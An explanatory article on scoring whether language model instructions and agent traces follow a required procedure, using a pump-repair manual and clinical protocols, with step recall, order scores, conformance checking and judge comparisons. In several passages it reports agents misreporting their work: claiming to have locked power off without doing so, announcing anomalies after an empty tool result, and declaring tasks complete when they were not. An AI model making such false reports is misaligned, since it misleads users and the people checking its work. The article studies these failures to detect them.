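# Measuring whether a language model's steps follow a required procedure, in troubleshooting and medical dialogue

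## What it means for a model's steps to follow a procedure

Large language models now give repair instructions, run support calls and guide patients through triage. Much of this work must follow steps already set out in a manufacturer's manual, a hospital protocol or a company policy. Procedural faithfulness is the agreement between the steps a model states or takes and the steps that such a document requires in the case at hand. It has to be measured separately from factual accuracy, because a model can make only true statements and still skip a step, take the wrong branch or give a step from the procedure at the wrong time.

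The quality standard ISO 9000:2015 defines a procedure as a "specified way to carry out an activity or a process", and the US standards agency NIST repeats this definition in its online lexicon entry *Procedure*. Pierobon (2024), in *Developing SOPs* (standard operating procedures), quotes a similar definition from the International Civil Aviation Organization, "specifications for conducting predetermined actions". Both definitions are too loose to score a model's steps against. For measurement, a procedure has to be a set of steps with an order, conditions and an end, and it has to be written down, which the ISO definition does not require. The reference is the written version that a scorer compares the model's steps with.

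The steps also have to follow the right document. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* points out that a reasonable-looking medical answer may conflict with a hospital's own triage process or escalation pathway. In chest pain or cardiac arrest, a small deviation from protocol can matter a good deal. An answer that follows one hospital's protocol may deviate from another's, even when both protocols are sensible.

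Take a pump that will not start, and a manual with seven steps:

1. Lock the power off.
2. Inspect the fuse.
3. If the fuse is blown, fit a 10 A (ten-ampere) fuse.
4. If the fuse is intact, tighten the motor cable.
5. Unlock the power.
6. Restart the pump.
7. If the pump is still dead, call a technician.

No user should carry out all seven steps, because steps 3 and 4 are mutually exclusive and step 7 applies only after a failed restart. The active steps are the ones the procedure requires for a particular user and situation. If the fuse is blown and the restart succeeds, steps 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 are active. If the fuse is intact and the pump does not restart, steps 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7 are active. A scorer therefore has to know the facts of the case before counting steps.

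### Truth, support and procedure

Suppose the fuse is blown and a model gives the following reply, Answer A: inspect the fuse, fit a 10 A fuse, restart.

We can check whether each statement in a reply is true, whether the source document supports it, and whether the reply's steps as a whole follow the procedure. A reply can pass one of these checks and fail another. "A jammed motor can blow a fuse" is true, but it isn't in the pump manual. If the manual has a misprint and the pump really takes a 6 A fuse, then "this pump takes a 10 A fuse" is false even though the manual fully supports it. Answer A's three statements are all correct and come from the manual, but its steps don't follow the procedure, and a user who follows them puts a hand into a live circuit.

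The usual measure of support is the claim support rate, which is the fraction of separate claims in the output that the source supports. In Answer A, step 2 of the manual supports "inspect the fuse", step 3 supports "fit a 10 A fuse" (given that the fuse is blown), and step 6 supports "restart", so the rate is 3/3, or 100%. The missing instruction to lock the power off does not lower the rate, because the rate counts only claims that the model wrote. Order does not affect it either. If the answer told the user to restart the pump, fit a fuse and then inspect it, the rate would still be 3/3.

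This reflects the rate's origin more than a defect in it. The vocabulary of faithfulness comes from research on automatic summarization, where the worry was that systems would invent facts. In *Faithful to the Original*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) found made-up facts in nearly 30% of the outputs of a leading summarizer of the day. In one example, the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims had been postponed, but the summary said that Bosnian Muslims "postponed". They used "summary faithfulness" to mean agreement with the facts in the source, and believed they were the first to study it in summaries that a system writes in its own words.

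*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from truth. It defines a hallucination as any stretch of text in a summary that the source document does not support. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the document, and an extrinsic one adds material from outside it. For example, one system added the year 2016 to a summary of an article about the London mayoral election. The year was right, but the article did not mention it, so the addition was true but unfaithful. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries in the study contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

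Later metrics address the same kind of task. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, by Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, covers summarization, question answering and translation. One method it describes extracts subject-predicate-object facts from the source and the output, then checks each set against the other. This method would detect that Answer A omits the lock-off. But it would penalize the answer equally for omitting the motor cable and the technician, which this user does not need. It also could not check the order of the steps, because the extracted facts are unordered.

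In 2026 several papers distinguished "procedural hallucination" from all this, but they defined it differently. In February, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib et al., 2026) used the term narrowly, for a model's failure to report a value already in its own context. For example, a model counts the r's in "strawberry" correctly, letter by letter, and then gives a different total. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse et al., 2026), a May study of AI agents in industrial maintenance, applied the term to an agent that skips, reorders or fabricates a required step, or claims to have completed a step it never took. In October, *DIALFORK* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello et al., 2026) sorted such failures in dialogue into four types of deviation and stated the contrast with factual error most plainly: "no single utterance need be false". The same month, *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts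 with Skills* (2026) defined the term as using a plausible retrieved detail that the governing procedure forbids, such as eggs from a classic tiramisu recipe in a vegan one.

For a repair manual, the useful sense of "hallucination" is the one in Badave and colleagues and in Burdisso and colleagues. In this sense, a procedural hallucination is a departure from the required procedure, including an omission, even if every sentence is true. Some medical work separates omissions from hallucinations. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, on hospital discharge instructions, uses "hallucination" only for clinical information that the model added, and treats missing information needed for safe care as a second kind of error. By that definition, Answer A contains no hallucination.

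### How a sequence of steps fails

The examples below assume a blown fuse and a pump that starts again once the user has replaced it.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | The answer never mentions locking the power off. |
| Invented step | The answer adds "drain the pump housing", which is nowhere in the manual. |
| Wrong order | The user inspects the fuse and only then locks the power off. |
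| Wrong branch | The model has the user tighten the motor cable, a real step meant for an intact fuse. |
| Wrong quantity | The model specifies a 16 A fuse. |
| Failure to stop | The pump is running, and the model still sends for a technician. |
| False report | A model with control of the power switch writes that it has locked the power off, but it never issued the command. |

Much of this list has a counterpart in research on people filmed cooking or mending bicycles. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (Loginova and Keller, 2026) uses five types of mistake. Four are edits that turn one sequence into another: deletion, insertion, substitution and transposition. The fifth, wrong execution, is the right step with the wrong details. A wrong branch is a kind of substitution, and a wrong quantity is a kind of wrong execution.

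Some people would not count the quantity as procedural. The survey *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (2025) separates procedural mistakes, such as skipped or unnecessary actions, from executional ones, such as poor technique or bad timing, and a wrong fuse would probably count as executional. This distinction is hard to apply to a model that gives instructions. The manual specifies 10 A, so the number is part of the step, and with a 16 A fuse the wiring may overheat before the fuse blows.

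Some departures from a procedure are harmless, and a measure that flags them all will be useless in practice. Loginova and Keller ask whether the deviation, if left uncorrected, would plausibly change the intended outcome, invalidate a prerequisite for a later step, or produce an incorrect intermediate state. Fetching the spare fuse before locking the power off does none of these things. Answer A probably still gets the pump started, which is the intended outcome, but it produces an incorrect intermediate state because the circuit is live when it should not be. A test that checked only whether the pump runs would pass this answer.

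Omissions bring two further difficulties, one of which is timing. A skipped step does not occur at a particular moment, so *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) treats any alert during the task as provisional and confirms omissions only at the end, because the person might still do the step. This is too lenient for the pump, where locking the power off after the user has handled the fuse does not correct the error. *HelpMeOut* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks, partly addresses this. It also confirms omissions at the end by default, but where the missing step has an earlier visible consequence, such as the person putting an item into storage before processing it, it records a separate error, called anticipation, at that earlier point.

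The other difficulty is double counting. Answer A omits both step 1, locking the switch, and step 5, unlocking it. Step 5 is unnecessary if the switch was never locked, so the two omissions could count as one mistake or two. *EgoErrorVQA* (2026) addresses a similar problem with ordering by counting an action as an ordering error even if it is wrong only because an earlier step was out of order. Omissions also need a rule, and the choice of rule will affect the scores.

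Failure to stop resembles what *HelpMeOut* lists as perseveration, which is repeating an action that should happen only once, such as taking an extra dose of a pill. Unlike the other failures, a false report concerns whether what a model says matches what it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes an overclaim, which is judged against the agent's own tool records, from an ordinary hallucination, which is judged against the input or world knowledge. A false report about one step is narrower than what *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls false success, where the agent says the whole task is complete but the state of the system shows otherwise.

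### Instructions, conversations and traces

The kind of output affects what a scorer can detect. Written instructions are the simplest case because the whole text is available at once and someone other than the model will carry it out. If the model does not know the state of the fuse, faithful instructions must include both branches with their conditions, so the sentence about the motor cable belongs in them.

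An instruction that appears in a procedure may still be a mistake at a given point in a conversation. For example, once the user has reported a blown fuse, telling them to check the cable no longer follows the procedure. Burdisso and colleagues describe the logic of such a conversation as a set of states, a set of actions open to the agent, a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the user's latest input, and an objective. Users also send messages that no branch at the current step covers, such as "it smells of burning". A model may respond with forced mapping, which means giving a step from the procedure that the message didn't call for.

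A trace is the record of the actions a model took, such as its calls to software tools and the results that came back. With a trace, a reader can detect a false report that would seem credible from the final answer alone. Badave and colleagues show a trace from an agent that had to look for anomalies in the water flow of an industrial chiller. The detection tool returned an empty result, but the system told the user that it had found anomalies.

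Traces also show that a run with a good outcome can contain violations. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) separately check whether an agent's actions comply with policy, whether it states the policy accurately, whether it describes its own actions accurately, and whether it passes on retrieved data correctly. They applied these checks, along with some on how well the agent served the user, to three models on τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail service tasks. Depending on the model and the domain, 27–78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation. Some violations are small, such as the 11 instances reported in *Willful Disobedience* (2026) in which an agent did arithmetic in plain text instead of calling the calculator tool that its instructions required. If the total was right, the outcome score could still be perfect.

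### The statistics in plain words

Step recall is the share of active steps that appear in the answer, and step precision is the share of the answer's steps that are active. Answer A includes three of the five active steps and no others, so its recall is 3/5, or 60%, and its precision is 3/3, or 100%. Recall gives every step equal weight. An answer that stopped after the new fuse, omitting steps 5 and 6, would also score 60%, even though it would leave its user with a dead pump rather than a risk of shock.

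Precision and recall also describe how well a detector finds faulty outputs. Badave and colleagues had a language model and human reviewers label 224 traces for hallucinations of any kind. Both flagged 141 and both cleared 35; the model alone flagged 36, and the humans alone flagged 12. If the human labels are taken as correct, the model's precision is 141 out of 177 (79.7%) and its recall is 141 out of 153 (92.2%). The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that a detector wrongly flags, here 36 out of 71 (51%). Precision is fairly high despite this rate only because most of the traces, 153 out of 224, were faulty.

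Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The model and the humans agreed on 78.6% of the traces, but two raters flagging at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 61%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives 0.456 here. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. A detector that flagged every trace would have agreed with the humans on 68% of the traces but had a kappa of 0.

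Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters. It works even when raters skip some items, and it can weight disagreements by size, so that on a five-point severity scale a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts less than one between 1 and 5. Its values are interpreted like kappa's.

Kendall's tau compares two orderings of the same items. It is the number of pairs of items that both orderings place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical orderings give 1, reversed orderings give −1, and unrelated orderings give values near 0. If a model gives all five active steps for the pump but puts the fuse inspection before the lock-off, nine of the ten pairs agree and one does not, so tau is 0.8, which is high for such a dangerous swap. Burdisso and colleagues use tau differently. They make altered versions of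 a dialogue that depart from the procedure at four different points, and check whether a metric ranks the earliest departure as the furthest from the original.

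## Writing the procedure as a graph and matching the model's steps to it

Before a scorer can say that Answer A covers 60% of the pump procedure, they must decide that five of the manual's seven steps apply to this user and that "restart" in the answer means step 6. An error in either decision distorts every score that follows.

### From a manual to a reference

*ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning an ordinary written procedure into a graph. The method splits the text into separate obligations. Each one gets a short label, a type (such as action, decision or validation), a mark for whether it is required, and the source passage it came from. The quoted passage lets a second person check that the document contains the step. The method then adds arrows between obligations to show dependencies, such as "requires" or "branches to". The obligations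 are the graph's points (nodes), and the arrows are its edges.

The pump manual becomes a graph with seven nodes. An arrow runs from locking the power off to inspecting the fuse. From the inspection, an arrow labelled "blown" leads to the new fuse and another labelled "intact" leads to the motor cable. Both routes rejoin at unlocking the power. After the restart, one arrow leads to the technician if the pump still doesn't run, and another leads to the end.

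Some rules apply throughout the procedure. If the manual says never to work on the pump with wet hands, drawing that rule as a step would suggest that the user can complete it and move on. Singh and colleagues call such rules "invariants" and score them separately. Each of their procedures has three to five, covering matters such as privacy, tone and not making things up.

The scorer then selects the active steps. It keeps the branch that matches the facts of the case, everything that branch depends on, and the invariants that apply, and drops the rest. Without this selection, answers would be scored against all seven steps of the manual. Answer A would have a recall of 3/7, and a perfect answer would reach only 5/7 because it would lose marks for omitting two steps that this user should not take.

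Selecting the active steps is harder when some facts emerge only during the conversation. At the start of a repair, for example, nobody knows whether a restart will work. In a test, the evaluator can fix these facts in advance and so know the active steps before the first message. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond IVR* to build JourneyBench, a customer-support benchmark. They list every path through a procedure's graph, choose one, and set the tool responses that decide each branch so that the conversation should follow that path.

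Drawing these graphs by hand is slow, and published attempts to automate it have found steps far more reliably than the links between them. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Procedural Graph Extraction with Structural and Logical Refinement*, had several models turn documents into graphs and then repair them using feedback from simulated runs. They scored the results by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. With GPT-4o, the F1 was 0.782 for actions, 0.484 for plain "then" links and 0.357 for links that carry a condition. Links score lower partly because they count only if the nodes at both ends also match, but conditional links also score well below plain ones. Singh and colleagues found a similar gap between nodes and links when they asked models to reconstruct their hand-checked graphs from the text. GPT-5.4 recovered 55% of the nodes and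 31% of the links, and GPT-4o recovered 38% and under 10%.

Newer models may well do better, but errors in the links matter a lot here. If the reference is missing the arrow from the lock-off to the inspection, no order score can detect that an answer reverses the two steps.

People still need to check the graph. Balaji and colleagues had a model write ten graphs in under an hour, and asked five contact-centre agents to judge each one on logic, coherence and difficulty. Only four passed every check with all five agents. *PADME* (2025), a system that converts operating procedures and troubleshooting guides into decision graphs, shows the graph to experts for correction, because errors should be easier to spot in a diagram than in pages of text.

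### Lists, flowcharts, partial orders and rules

A graph is one way to write the reference, and the choice of format affects which answers pass. The simplest option is a fixed list for each case, here steps 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, the documentation for a commercial testing service, describes several ways to compare such a list with an agent's tool calls. Exact match requires the same calls in the same order. In-order match also allows extra calls, and any-order match ignores the order as well. In-order match would pass an answer that gives all five pump steps correctly but also has the user tighten the motor cable.

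Balaji and colleagues score a JourneyBench conversation zero if any tool call is missing, extra or misplaced. This strict rule is defensible where each call changes a customer's account, but it gives a harmless second lookup the same score as a skipped identity check.

Lenient list scores can also mislead. *Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention* (Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar, 2026) examines a benchmark that counts matching calls from the start of the list until the first difference, then divides by the length of the required list. Extra calls after a complete correct sequence don't lower the score, although the benchmark's designers read it as penalizing irrelevant extra steps. A repair assistant that fixed the pump and then called a technician anyway would get full marks. Of 1,532 results, 218 (14.2%) had a perfect score despite not matching the reference. Dividing by the length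 of the longer list instead removes the fault, and it changed which system came first.

A flowchart shows all the branches of a procedure at once. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, converts written procedures into directed graphs because free text full of conditions is too ambiguous for automatic scoring. A flowchart is also "closed", the term *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) uses for models that forbid whatever they do not specify. Closed models suit troubleshooting a pump better than treating patients. *Declarative Guideline Conformance Checking of Clinical Treatments* (Grüger, Geyer and colleagues, 2022) reports that an earlier attempt to write a melanoma guideline as a flow model found it almost impossible to include every acceptable variation. The researchers on that attempt also had to remove events such as psychological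 counselling from the patient records before checking them, because the model had no place for them.

A partial order records only which steps must come before which others, and leaves the rest of the ordering free. *Beyond Control-Flow* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which no step comes before itself, and if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c. Suppose the pump manual also told the user to fetch a spare fuse before fitting it. The user could fetch it before the lock-off, between the lock-off and the inspection, or after the inspection. A partial order accepts all three sequences, but a fixed list accepts only one. A partial order cannot express "either the fuse or the cable", so it needs a separate way to represent choices, or the scorer must first remove the inactive branch.

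An implementation can easily lose this flexibility. In *WorkflowPerturb* (2026), a test of metrics for multi-step workflows, the ideal score compares an output with every ordering that the graph permits. The number of orderings can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the implementation uses only the order in which the reference happens to list the steps, and scores order as if the graph were a fixed list.

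The last option is a set of independent rules, such as "never touch the fuse before locking the power off". Rule sets are "open", meaning they allow whatever they do not forbid. They are common in medicine. *Reviewing Uses of Regulatory Compliance Monitoring* (2025) counted eleven studies that checked conformance with rule-based techniques alone, eight of them in healthcare. To rewrite their melanoma guideline this way, Grüger and colleagues drew 39 of its statements at random, set aside five that were optional and nine for which the database had no suitable data, and turned the other 25 into rules in workshops with doctors. The counselling sessions no longer caused problems, because no rule covered them.

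A set of rules misses any requirement that its writers forget to include. *Multiperspective Conformance Analysis of Central Venous Catheter Installation Procedure* (2019) uses ten rules for inserting a catheter, such as anaesthetizing the patient only once, and reports choosing them by intuition. Clinicians would have to choose the rules for any real use.

| Reference | Sound answer it may penalize | Faulty answer it may pass |
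|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The user fetches the spare fuse earlier than the list has it. | The user also tightens the cable, if the score allows extra steps. |
| Flowchart | The user wipes dust off the fuse holder, which the chart does not mention. | The user takes the cable branch with a blown fuse, if the scorer does not know the state of the fuse. |
| Partial order | The user reverses two steps that the manual numbers in sequence only for convenience. | The user takes needless steps between the required ones, if nobody also scores precision. |
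| Rules | The user handles the fuse without the lock-off, but has already disconnected the pump from the mains. | The answer contains no steps at all, if the rules only forbid things. |

### Granularity and alternative routes

Manuals differ in how finely they divide the work, and so do models. These differences can change recall even when the answer stays the same. Suppose the reference splits "fit a 10 A fuse" into taking out the old fuse, inserting the new one and closing the holder, so that this user has seven active steps. If Answer A's single instruction to fit a fuse counts as one of them, its recall drops from 3/5 to 3/7, or 43%. If it counts as all three, recall rises to 5/7, or 71%.

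Singh and colleagues handle this with a hierarchy that places finer steps under a broad task. A general statement can satisfy the broad task where the procedure allows that level of detail, but if the procedure requires a finer step separately, leaving it out still counts as an omission. Someone has to decide which steps can go unstated and which must be stated. For example, an instruction to replace a fuse doesn't need to mention taking out the old one, because the user will almost certainly do that anyway, but "fix the fuse safely" should not count as an instruction to lock the power off.

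A procedure can have more than one valid route. For example, a user might isolate the pump at the building's breaker panel instead of at the pump's own switch. If an electrician would accept this, the reference should list it as an alternative. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for building tests of tool-using agents, defines checks and accepts every sequence of calls that satisfies them all, so it doesn't need a single reference answer.

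Another approach is to reward runs that resemble good ones. *AgentLens* (2026), which scores software-engineering agents, compares each run with a graph of states for the task, but 65% of its score depends on whether the run moves forward without backtracking and how it divides its time between stages. Although this allows for unusual but competent solutions, it is too lenient for a safety procedure. An agent could do well on these measures by moving steadily from inspection to repair to restart, even if it left the power on throughout.

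### Matching the answer to the reference

With the active steps fixed, the scorer has to find them in the model's output. Singh and colleagues do this in three stages.

1. A language model reads the output and lists the steps it contains, quoting the words that support each one. It does not see the reference, so it cannot simply copy the expected steps. The program discards any step whose quotation is missing from the output.
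2. The program gives each pair of an extracted step and a reference step a similarity score, and rejects pairs that score below 0.35.
3. From the remaining pairs it picks the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity.

Their similarity score is a simple count of shared words. It removes common words such as "a" and "the", then computes

similarity = 0.65 × (shared words ÷ all distinct words in either step) + 0.35 × (shared words ÷ words in the shorter step).

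If the manual has "fit a 10 A fuse" and an answer has "fit a 13 A fuse", removing the common words leaves {fit, 10, fuse} and {fit, 13, fuse}, which share two of four distinct words. The similarity is 0.65 × 2/4 + 0.35 × 2/3, or about 0.56. This is well above the threshold, so the wrong fuse counts as the right step. But "isolate the electricity supply" shares no words except "the" with "lock the power off", so it scores 0, although the two mean the same for this purpose. If the program treats "not" as a common word, as many do, "do not lock the power off" perfectly matches the instruction it contradicts, unless the extraction stage has already left out the negated step.

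Other systems compare meaning instead of words. *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (2024) uses a model called Sentence-BERT to convert each step into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences of similar meaning. *WorkflowPerturb* does the same and accepts pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8. *SpatiaLQA* (2026) asks GPT-4o to judge, yes or no, whether each pair matches. Language models can do this matching well. In *PSPA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of smartphone tasks, a model's matches between traces and a task graph agreed with human annotators 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0.86. That figure may not hold for repair advice, though, because a paragraph of advice is less tidy than a record of taps in an app.

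The one-to-one rule stops a single vague line, such as "deal with the power", from counting as both the lock-off and the unlocking. The program also has to choose all the pairs together. Suppose an answer contains the lines "switch the power" and "cut the power". "Switch the power" scores 0.8 with the lock-off and 0.7 with the unlocking, while "cut the power" scores 0.7 and 0.2. If the program takes the best pair first, it matches "switch the power" to the lock-off and leaves "cut the power" without an acceptable match. The best overall assignment matches "cut the power" to the lock-off and "switch the power" to the unlocking, for a total of 1.4. The Hungarian algorithm is the standard method for finding this assignment.

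The matching rule can change rankings as well as scores. *NoRA* (2026), which tests models on choosing reasonable actions from first-person video, scored the same outputs twice, once pairing each action with its closest counterpart and once pairing actions one-to-one. Every system scored lower under the one-to-one rule. The top two kept their places, but the middle of the ranking changed, and one model fell from fourth to last.

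### Step recall, step precision and order score

The three scores follow directly from the matches:

- step recall = required active steps with a match ÷ all required active steps
- step precision = steps in the output with a match ÷ all steps in the output
- order score = required "this before that" relations that the output respects ÷ all such relations

An output satisfies a relation between two steps only if it contains both in the right order. An optional step can count towards precision but not recall, so a model isn't penalized for including it or leaving it out.

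Answer B, a second reply to the user with the blown fuse, has five steps: inspect the fuse, lock the power off, fit a 13 A fuse, unlock the power, and restart. The active steps form a chain with four relations: 1 before 2, 2 before 3, 3 before 5, and 5 before 6.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps given | 2, 3, 6 | 2, 1, 3, 5, 6 |
| Step recall | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| Step precision | 3/3 | 5/5 |
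| Order score | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Answer B has perfect recall and precision, but it tells the user to inspect a fuse while the circuit is live and then to install the wrong fuse, a 13 A one. The order score reflects the first error, but none of the three scores reflects the second. Finding that error requires a separate check of each step's details against the manual.

Answer A scores 1/4 on order even though every step it gives is in the right order. It fails three relations only because steps 1 and 5 are missing, so the order score partly duplicates recall. To measure misordering alone, a scorer can count only relations whose steps are both present. Answer A then scores 1/1, and Answer B still scores 3/4.

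The scores also depend on which relations the scorer counts. The four above are the ones that do not follow from the others. If the scorer also counts implied relations, such as step 1 before step 6, there are ten, and the scores become 3/10 for Answer A and 9/10 for Answer B. Kendall's tau, which also counts every pair, is 0.8 for Answer B. It is 1 for Answer A because it covers only the three steps that are present, and those are in order.

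*Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) scores the order of steps in laboratory protocols in two ways, one strict and one graded. The graded score is the length of the longest sequence of reference steps that appears in the output in the right order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the reference. Answer A gets 3/5 and Answer B gets 4/5. The paper prefers the strict score for judging protocols that someone will carry out, and keeps the graded one mainly for training, where partial credit helps a model improve. The same division makes sense for repairs, because a score of 4/5 is useful for tracking progress but isn't enough to justify letting a customer open the pump.

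### Conformance checking

Companies had this problem long before language models. Process mining studies business processes through the records that computer systems keep of them, and one branch, conformance checking, compares those records with the prescribed process. *AgentLTL* (2026) adapts conformance checking to the tool calls of language-model agents. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes three main groups of techniques, each producing a "fitness" score for how well a record follows the process.

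Rule-based techniques derive rules from the process and count how many the record breaks. Take four rules for the pump:

- Do not touch the fuse or the cable before locking the power off.
- Do not both replace the fuse and tighten the cable.
- After locking the power off, unlock it.
- Do not restart the pump while the power is locked off.

Answers A and B each break only the first of the four rules, so each scores 3/4. But Answer A passes the third rule only because it never locks the power. Grüger and colleagues avoid such empty passes by counting only the rules that a case triggers, which lowers Answer A's score to 2/3 and leaves Answer B's at 3/4.

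In token replay, each step takes a token from the position before it and puts one in the position after it. If a step has no token to take, the program supplies one and records it as missing. Any token left over at the end counts as remaining. Answer A starts with the inspection, so the program supplies the token that locking the power should have produced. It supplies another at the restart, because no step unlocked the power. Fitness is usually calculated as 1 minus the average of two ratios, missing tokens to consumed tokens and remaining tokens to produced tokens. Answer A has two missing of four consumed and two remaining of four produced, so it scores 0.50. Answer B has one of six in each case, so it scores 0.83.

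Rehse and colleagues call the third group, alignments, the current state of the art. An alignment compares the record with the closest complete path through the process. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) defines three kinds of move for this comparison. In a synchronous move, the same step occurs in both the record and the process. In a model move, the process requires a step that the record lacks. In a log move, the record contains a step that the process does not allow at that point. Model moves and log moves carry a penalty, synchronous moves do not, and the best alignment is the one with the lowest total penalty.

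Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining*, use alignments to compare the reasoning of two language models on mathematics problems, and write out the fitness formula in full:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment ÷ cost of the worst case)

In the worst case nothing matches, so every step in the record and every step on the shortest path through the process is an unmatched move. Each unmatched move adds a penalty of 1. Answer A needs two model moves, for locking and unlocking the power. Its worst case is 3 + 5 = 8, so its fitness is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. For Answer B, the program can remove the early inspection with a log move and put it back after the lock-off with a model move. The penalty is again 2, and the worst case is 5 + 5 = 10, so the fitness is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80.

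Answer B scores higher than Answer A on recall, order score and alignment fitness. Its recall is 40 points higher because it omits no steps, and would be just as high if the steps were in reverse order. Its order score is 50 points higher because it satisfies more of the required relations. Its alignment fitness is 5 points higher only because it is longer. Both answers need the same amount of repair, since omitting two steps counts as much as misplacing one. If Answer B also told the user to wipe the pump casing, its fitness would be 1 − 3/11 = 0.73, below Answer A's, but its recall and order score would not change.

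Fitness has a simple formula when each unmatched step carries a penalty of 1 and there is only one correct path. Let n be the number of steps in the output, m the number in the reference, and L the length of the longest sequence of reference steps that the output gives in order. The best alignment leaves n − L output steps and m − L reference steps unmatched, so fitness is 2L ÷ (n + m), which is an F1 score. *AVTrace* (2026), a benchmark for audio and video models, uses this formula for ordered step matching. The score combines omissions, additions and misplaced steps into one number, so it doesn't show which occurred.

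Different deviations can carry different penalties. Schwanen and van der Aalst point out that removing some activities from a process may be harmless while removing others would be disastrous. Suppose a missing lock-off has a penalty of 5 and every other deviation has a penalty of 1. Answer A drops to 1 − 6/12 = 0.50, which seems fair, but Answer B rises to 1 − 2/14 = 0.86. Answer B's error can be explained as an inspection that came too early or a lock-off that came too late. The algorithm picks the explanation with the lower penalty, which treats only the inspection as misplaced. As a result, the penalty meant to protect the user raises the score of an answer that puts the user's hand near a live fuse. A separately scored, firm rule that the lock-off comes first avoids this.

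Even when all edits count equally, several alignments may tie for best, and which steps are marked as wrong then depends on how the software breaks the tie. Zhang and colleagues studied 1,586 pairs of agent runs that a previous paper had compared by counting edits, and asked whether the differences within each pair came early or late. Two tie-breaking rules, both giving the minimum number of edits, led to different answers for 55.9% of the pairs. In such cases the total number of edits is safe to report, but the step where the model went wrong may not be.

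Alignment software that simply minimizes the total penalty for mismatches can also produce absurd corrections. Grüger and colleagues note that it may propose deleting a patient's disease from the record, so they had doctors write the acceptable corrections by hand. Computing time is less of a concern for repair manuals. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that finding the best alignment is computationally very hard for many general classes of process, but it is tractable for simple branching structures in which each activity appears once, as it does in the pump manual.

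### Testing the method on planted failures

Singh and colleagues tested their matching method against language models acting as judges. They wrote graphs for ten procedures, including aircraft inspection, patient intake, dangerous goods and customer service, and checked them by hand. Each procedure had 20 queries, and each query had a correct execution, for 200 in all. They made six faulty copies of every execution, each with one failure: an omitted step, a wrong branch, two steps in the wrong order, an extra action, a broken invariant, or a final output in the wrong form. Together, the correct and faulty executions made 1,400 cases, with about ten active steps in each.

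GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B served as judges. Some judges saw only the final response, and others also saw the trace. In a further version, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 also received the graph of active steps, but still gave an overall verdict without matching the model's steps to it. In the results below, "right kind" means the evaluator also named the type of failure correctly.

| Evaluator | Correct verdicts | Right kind | Faulty cases missed | Clean cases flagged |
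|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-only judges, average | 0.495 | 0.400 | 58.4% | 2.6% |
| Trace-aware judges, average | 0.570 | 0.468 | 49.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with trace | 0.751 | 0.749 | 29.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with graph | 0.751 | 0.751 | 29.0% | 0% |
| Matching, audited graphs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Matching, steps extracted by GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0% | 0% |
| Matching, steps extracted by GPT-5.4 | 0.982 | 0.903 | 0% | 12.5% |
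| Matching, steps extracted by Qwen2.5-7B | 0.944 | 0.660 | 0% | 39.5% |

The first column combines clean and faulty cases. Since 1,200 of the 1,400 cases are faulty, an evaluator that flagged everything would score 0.857, higher than any of the judges. The last two columns are therefore more informative. They show that the judges rarely raised false alarms but missed many failures.

The output-only judges never correctly identified an omission, a swap or an extra action. They had little chance of detecting some of these, because many of the planted failures leave the final answer plausible. GPT-5.4 was given the graph of active steps, but it still labelled 157 of the 200 omissions and 185 of the 200 swaps as clean. Having the right reference was evidently not enough. GPT-5.4 also had to compare the steps taken with the graph one by one, and a simple matching program did this far more reliably.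 Stronger judges, or the same judges told to go through the steps one at a time, might narrow the gap.

The perfect score with audited graphs shows only that the metric is well built, not that the program can find steps in real prose, because the program reads no text in that condition. The researchers created each failure by altering a correct execution, then gave the program both the expected and altered steps, labeled with their true identities. Deleting a required step therefore had to lower step recall, the share of required steps that appear in the list. For broken invariants, the score came directly from the researchers' own labels. The test is still useful because it shows that each failure changes the intended score and leaves unrelated scores alone. An omission, for instance, lowered average step recall to 0.895 and the order score to 0.762, while precision stayed at 1.

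The last three rows of the table come closer to answering that question. In these tests, a language model extracted the steps from the text, and the program matched them by shared words. The program still missed no faulty cases. With GPT-5.4 as the extractor, however, it flagged 25 of the 200 clean cases and labelled every one an omission, which suggests that the extractor had overlooked a step or worded it too differently to match. With GPT-4o, it raised no false alarms but correctly labelled only 41.5% of the extra actions.

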